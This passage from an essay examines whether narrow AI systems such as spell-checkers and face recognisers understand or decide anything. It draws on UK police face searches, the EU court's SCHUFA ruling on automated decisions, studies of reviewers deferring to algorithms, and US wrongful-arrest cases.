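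The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that narrow systems contain a model of the world, but it doesn't prove that they lack one. Othello-GPT was trained only to predict the next move, yet it kept track of the board because that was a good way to find legal moves. Richens and colleagues say that, even for general agents, the theorem shows only that a model can be extracted from the agent's choices. It doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan, and they make no claim about what the agent knows.

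### Understanding a narrow subject

A watchmaker may understand watches and nothing else mechanical. Philosophers who compare subjects by size usually say that wide ones are harder to understand than narrow ones because there are more connections to grasp, which implies that narrow subjects can be understood too. Liu and colleagues' network, which only predicts orbits, is a good example. With a short memory, it came closer to Newton's laws than a much larger network had.

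Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, proposes a definition that suits such cases. A system understands some property of a subject if it has an internal model that tracks real regularities, stable links connect that model to the subject, and the system makes reliable predictions as a result. This kind of understanding comes in degrees, from none in a system that has memorised its examples to a lot in one whose compact model predicts well in a wide range of conditions. Freeborn intends the definition to be thin and doesn't claim that meeting it is enough for scientific understanding or for understanding in the ordinary sense.

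By this standard, even Kernighan and colleagues' spell-checker may understand a little about typing errors. Its table of slips is far shorter than a list of every possible typo, and it can rank corrections for new typos. But suppose the typist switches to a French keyboard, where the letters A and Q are swapped. Anyone who understood why people hit the wrong key would expect new slips straight away. The program would keep ranking corrections by the old slips until it had processed enough text from French keyboards, because its table records which slips happen but not where the keys are. It fails the dependence account even on typing errors, so the narrowness of its subject doesn't explain the failure.

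Freeborn argues that neural networks often do satisfy his definition, but in a "fractured" way. Their internal states rarely line up with the quantities a scientist would use, and their competence consists of many fragments that each work locally, with few general principles behind them. The first orbit network fits this description well because it predicted positions almost perfectly but had no single law of force. The face recogniser at the office gate might fit it too. It could have one fragment that handles beards and another that handles dim light, yet fail on a bearded man in dim light.

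If a face recogniser understands anything, it understands how similar photographs are. It doesn't understand the job of an accountant it recognises or why he comes to work, just as a spell-checker doesn't understand anything about an aunt mentioned in the text it checks. A better face recogniser might understand how faces change with age well enough to pick out a boyhood photograph of the man at the gate, but it still wouldn't understand that the boy or the man was a person.

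## Whether the system or a person decides

Police in the UK run about 25,000 face searches a month against the national collection of custody photographs. In each search, a program ranks the photographs by similarity, a trained operator looks for a match among the results, and an investigating officer may act on what the operator finds. The Home Office published these details in December 2025 and added that "No decisions are made by the algorithm". Two years earlier, the Court of Justice of the European Union had ruled that a credit score can be a decision even when a bank makes the final choice. The Home Office and the court seem to disagree because they use "decision" in different senses.

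### Selecting, settling and answering for

A program decides in the thin sense when it selects the output that does best on some criterion. Deciding in the demanding sense, as a person can, means choosing for reasons one can answer for. An event can also settle a matter for someone if what happens to that person follows from the event and nobody is likely to change the result.

Selecting an output, settling an outcome and choosing for reasons can each occur without the others. A coin toss settles which team kicks off, though the coin has no criterion or reasons. A magistrate chooses for reasons she can explain, but her ruling doesn't settle the case if a higher court reverses it. A spell-checker that underlines a colleague's name, "Teh", has only selected an output. If it changes the name to "The" and the writer sends the message without rereading it, the spell-checker has also settled how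 the name appears.

Suppose a detective submits a picture from a shop's security camera, and the program returns twenty photographs out of about 19 million, ranked by similarity. An operator may reject all twenty, but nobody reviews the photographs that the program left out. If the thief's photograph is one of those, then because of the program's selection, no operator will look at it unless other evidence leads the police to him.

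An engineer can explain that the program put a photograph first on its list because it scored 0.86, but the program can't defend that score or withdraw it when someone objects. A detective who arrests the man in the photograph needs reasonable grounds for suspecting him. She might say a witness saw him near the shop, and a court might find this too weak.

Or she might say only that the system listed him first. People often rely on instruments when they decide, as a doctor does when prescribing a drug because of a blood test, so her answer alone doesn't show that the program decided for her. It matters more whether she would have let the man go if his face hadn't seemed to match. If she would have arrested whoever came first, the program's ranking determined the arrest, but she is still responsible for it.

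### What the Home Office statement covers

Under the Home Office's rules, search results are intelligence, not evidence. An operator must compare the faces by eye, an investigating officer must check any match the operator confirms, and both must look for other evidence before the police act. The Home Office says operators of the replacement system will also make "their own decisions" based on its suggestions.

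The Home Office is right that the algorithm makes no decisions if deciding means choosing for reasons one can answer for. The statement is false if deciding means selecting an output, but that shouldn't worry anyone. It is harder to say whether the program settles what happens, because that depends on what officers actually do, and the rules describe only what they should do. The police and crime commissioners' association said there was no evidence so far that the software's bias had harmed anyone in an individual case, but according to DIGIT, a technology news site, it said this was "more by luck than design".

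People also affect the results before any search begins, as police chiefs did with the changes to the threshold that Wilding and Boffey reported.

### The SCHUFA ruling

The European case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA's scores estimate how likely someone is to do something, such as repay a loan, from the behaviour of people with similar characteristics. OQ asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held about her and to erase some that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and roughly how it calculates scores, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

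The Court of Justice rejected this defence in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The case turned on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. The court asked whether SCHUFA's scoring met each part of that description:

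- **A decision.** The GDPR doesn't define the word. Its preamble says that a decision "may include a measure" and gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The court concluded that the word is broad enough to cover the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness.
- **Solely automated.** A computer produces the score from personal data, and nobody disputed this.
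- **A significant effect.** The German court that referred the case had found that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, too low a score leads the bank to refuse in almost all cases.

The court therefore held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it.

It also pointed out that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, an applicant would lose her right to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision, because two companies had divided the work. The bank would have to provide this information but generally couldn't, because it doesn't know how the agency calculated the score. The agency does know, but on this reading it made no decision and so wouldn't have to tell her.

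This reasoning depends on how lenders behave. According to a legal commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), it is less clear that a score can be a decision, and the court relied on the German court's description of what lenders do. Suppose, with invented figures, that one bank refuses 98 of every 100 low-scoring applicants, while another reads each file and refuses 55. The court's argument clearly covers the first bank's applicants but may not cover the second's, although the same program scored both groups. So we can't tell whether a score is a decision in this sense by examining the program.

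The ruling doesn't apply directly to a UK police search, because the GDPR leaves criminal investigations to separate rules and the UK has left the EU. But we can still apply the court's test. Most people on a list of twenty candidates must be the wrong person, so officers can't be arresting almost everyone who appears on one. They might arrest almost everyone who comes first, if they rarely looked any further.

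### The wording of Article 22 and the UK rules

Article 22 allows a solely automated decision only when it is necessary for a contract with the person, when a law authorises it and protects the person's interests, or when the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Since the ruling, these conditions also apply to scoring like SCHUFA's. The German court doubted that German law authorised such scoring, because the relevant provision regulates the use of scores but not their production.

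This wording was still in force in October 2026, though the European Commission had proposed to change it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an April note on a compromise text, kept the prohibition but clarified that, under the exception for contracts, an automated decision could count as necessary even if a person could have made it. Without this clarification, someone might argue that an online lender never needs to automate a refusal because it could hire staff to read the applications. The member states agreed on a negotiating position in October. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, talks will begin once the European Parliament has agreed on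 its own.

In the UK, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with four new articles, which have applied since 5 February 2026, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes the change as a move from a prohibition to "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*. Organisations may now make most significant decisions automatically if they tell people about the decisions and let them comment, ask for human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply when a decision uses sensitive data, such as health data.

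Under the new rules, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". The rules for police data use the same phrase, and ministers can specify in regulations which kinds of case do or do not count as meaningful involvement. According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, the ICO's draft guidance would require a reviewer to have real authority to overrule the system, so having an employee approve whatever appears on the screen would not be enough. In a draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) reports evidence that organisations apply the requirement inconsistently.

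None of these rules depends on whether a machine has a mind. The Court of Justice looked at what a low score does to an applicant, and the test under the UK Act is what the human reviewer does. OQ would have the same rights whether or not SCHUFA's software had beliefs. The ICO's draft guidance comes closest to describing thought. It defines a decision as an outcome reached "after consideration or analysis" (quoted in Wiggin's *Automated decision-making*). "Consideration" suggests a person thinking, but a calculation can count as "analysis".

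The court didn't treat the software as the decision-maker either. The duties fall on the company that produces the score. The Home Office could therefore accept all of the court's reasoning and still say that the algorithm decides nothing. But it would have to add that a police force can make an automated decision by acting on a program's output without meaningful review.

### How far reviewers follow the system

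Reviewing a list of candidates is hard because the program has already picked out the people who look most like the one in the picture. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, using lists produced by a system that screens passport applications. Students made errors on more than half of the lists for adult faces. Passport officers who used the system daily did no better, but specialist facial examiners did better by 20 percentage points. Practice alone therefore doesn't seem to help much, but selection and intensive training may. The Home Office's assurance that a trained person reviews every match is more reassuring if the operators are trained like the examiners rather than like the passport officers.

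That study measured how well people review lists, but not whether the system's output influences them. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) tested that influence by asking 376 volunteers to rate how likely it was that the two faces in a pair showed the same person. Some saw each pair labelled as the same person or different people and were told that a computer had made the judgement. Others saw the same labels but were told that a human had made it, and a third group saw no labels.

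The labels moved the ratings by a full step on the response scale. The effect was the same whether volunteers thought the labels came from a computer or a human, although the volunteers said they trusted human identification less. Howard and colleagues also checked whether people had stopped looking carefully, which should have made them worse at telling the two kinds of pair apart. They were just as good at it with the labels as without them. The labels had changed how much resemblance people required before calling two faces a match.

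A system's label can make a reviewer miss more of the system's mistakes even if she looks at the faces just as carefully, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that her impression of resemblance averages 0 for photographs of different people and 1.5 for photographs of the same person, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. If she accepts a match whenever her impression is above 0.75, she accepts 77% of true matches and 23% of false ones. If the label "same person" lowers her cut-off to 0.25, she accepts 89% of true matches and 40% of false ones.

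A second reviewer helps less than we might expect for the same reason. If the two reviewers' errors were independent, about 5% of false matches would get past both of them at the stricter cut-off and 16% at the looser one. The true figures would probably be higher, since a face similar enough to fool the operator is likely to fool the officer too. The operator's confirmation also acts as a label, because the officer receives only photographs that the operator has already confirmed.

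Police officers might be more careful than the volunteers in the experiment, who faced no consequences if they sent the wrong person to prison. People also don't always defer to machines. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson studied judges in Kentucky after the state required them to consult a risk score when setting bail. Their practice changed noticeably at first, but over time they returned to their old habits. The same formula might therefore decide many cases in its first year and few of them several years later.

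### Wrongful arrests in the United States

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. He spent about 30 hours in custody. Kashmir Hill reported in *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm* (2020) that the police had submitted a picture from the shop's security camera for a face search, which returned an old driving licence photograph of Williams. The police put the photograph in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor, who picked him out. She had not witnessed the theft and had only watched the recording.

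The report of the search result carried a notice in capital letters that it was not a positive identification and did not give grounds for an arrest. The Home Office has a very similar rule that results are intelligence, not evidence. According to the American Civil Liberties Union, which represented Williams, his photograph was the ninth-best match on the program's list. People chose him from that list, put him in the line-up and obtained the warrant. Yet when Williams held the picture from the shop next to his face, one of the detectives remarked that the computer must have got it wrong.

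The detective blamed the computer for a series of choices that he and his colleagues had to answer for. His remark has some basis, since police would probably never have considered Williams without the search. But people can also get too much of the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a system she had little control over fails. If a police force gave an operator thirty seconds for each list, it would be unfair to put all the blame on her.

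The line-up also shows how a face search can weaken the evidence meant to check it. The search finds people who look like the person in the picture. If a witness then sees one of them beside five people chosen in some other way, she is likely to pick him, whether or not he is guilty. Her choice seems to support the match independently, but it depends on the same resemblance. In a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit police agreed not to arrest people based solely on a face search, or on a line-up that directly follows one.

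The *Washington Post*'s *Arrested by AI* (2025) counted at least eight people in the United States whom police had wrongfully arrested after a face recognition match. One of them, Porcha Woodruff, was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her for a carjacking. In most of these cases, officers could have ruled the suspect out with basic steps such as checking an alibi. The count covers only cases that became public, and police don't publish how many arrests follow a face search, so we can't tell from it how often this happens. But the cases show that police can let the program's suggestion decide whom they arrest, even when a rule requires human review.

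### Bullies made of triangles

The detective blamed a computer, but people also blame much simpler things. In the 1944 experiment mentioned earlier (*An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*), Heider and Simmel showed 34 students a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a small circle move around a rectangle with a flap that opens and closes. They asked the students to write down what happened. Only one student described the film almost entirely in geometric terms. The others described living things, usually people, and many told a connected story, such as two lovers escaping from a bully.

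Heider and Simmel asked another group of 36 students to interpret the movements as the actions of people, and to say what kind of person the large triangle was. Nearly all of them called it something like aggressive, mean or domineering. This is less surprising, since they had been told to treat the shapes as people, but they also agreed closely about who was the villain. They agreed because of the movements they saw, such as the large triangle repeatedly striking the small one, and not because they knew anything about what a triangle wants.

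### Less outrage at an algorithm

People seem less willing to see a motive when a program discriminates than when a person does. *Algorithmic discrimination causes less moral outrage than human discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2023) reports eight studies on sex discrimination in hiring. Participants read about a company whose hiring had discriminated against women. In some versions a person had made the selections, and in others an algorithm had. The samples included tech workers and members of the public recruited online.

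Participants were less outraged when an algorithm had discriminated than when a person had. They were also less likely to hold the company responsible or find it legally liable. Bigman and colleagues attribute the lower outrage to participants' belief that the algorithm was less motivated by prejudice than the person. A company also got less credit for reducing inequality if an algorithm had done it.

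It is reasonable to be angrier at a manager who despises women than at a program that has learned a pattern from old hiring records, but much less reasonable to excuse the company. The woman loses the job either way, and a company that could have tested the program on women's applications before using it can be held responsible for not doing so. Article 22 avoids this problem because its test concerns the effect on the applicant and doesn't require proof that anyone was prejudiced.

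These experiments show which cues lead people to see motives. Movement can be enough, as in the film, and people see less prejudice in the same hiring outcome once they learn that an algorithm produced it. But a judgement is good evidence about a machine only if a different machine would have led to a different judgement. The students would have seen a bully whatever was true of the triangle. Bigman and colleagues' participants may well have been right that the algorithm wasn't prejudiced, but they had read only a short description of it. They would probably have said the same about a program that found new ways to reject women each time its developers blocked the old ones, unless the description had mentioned this.
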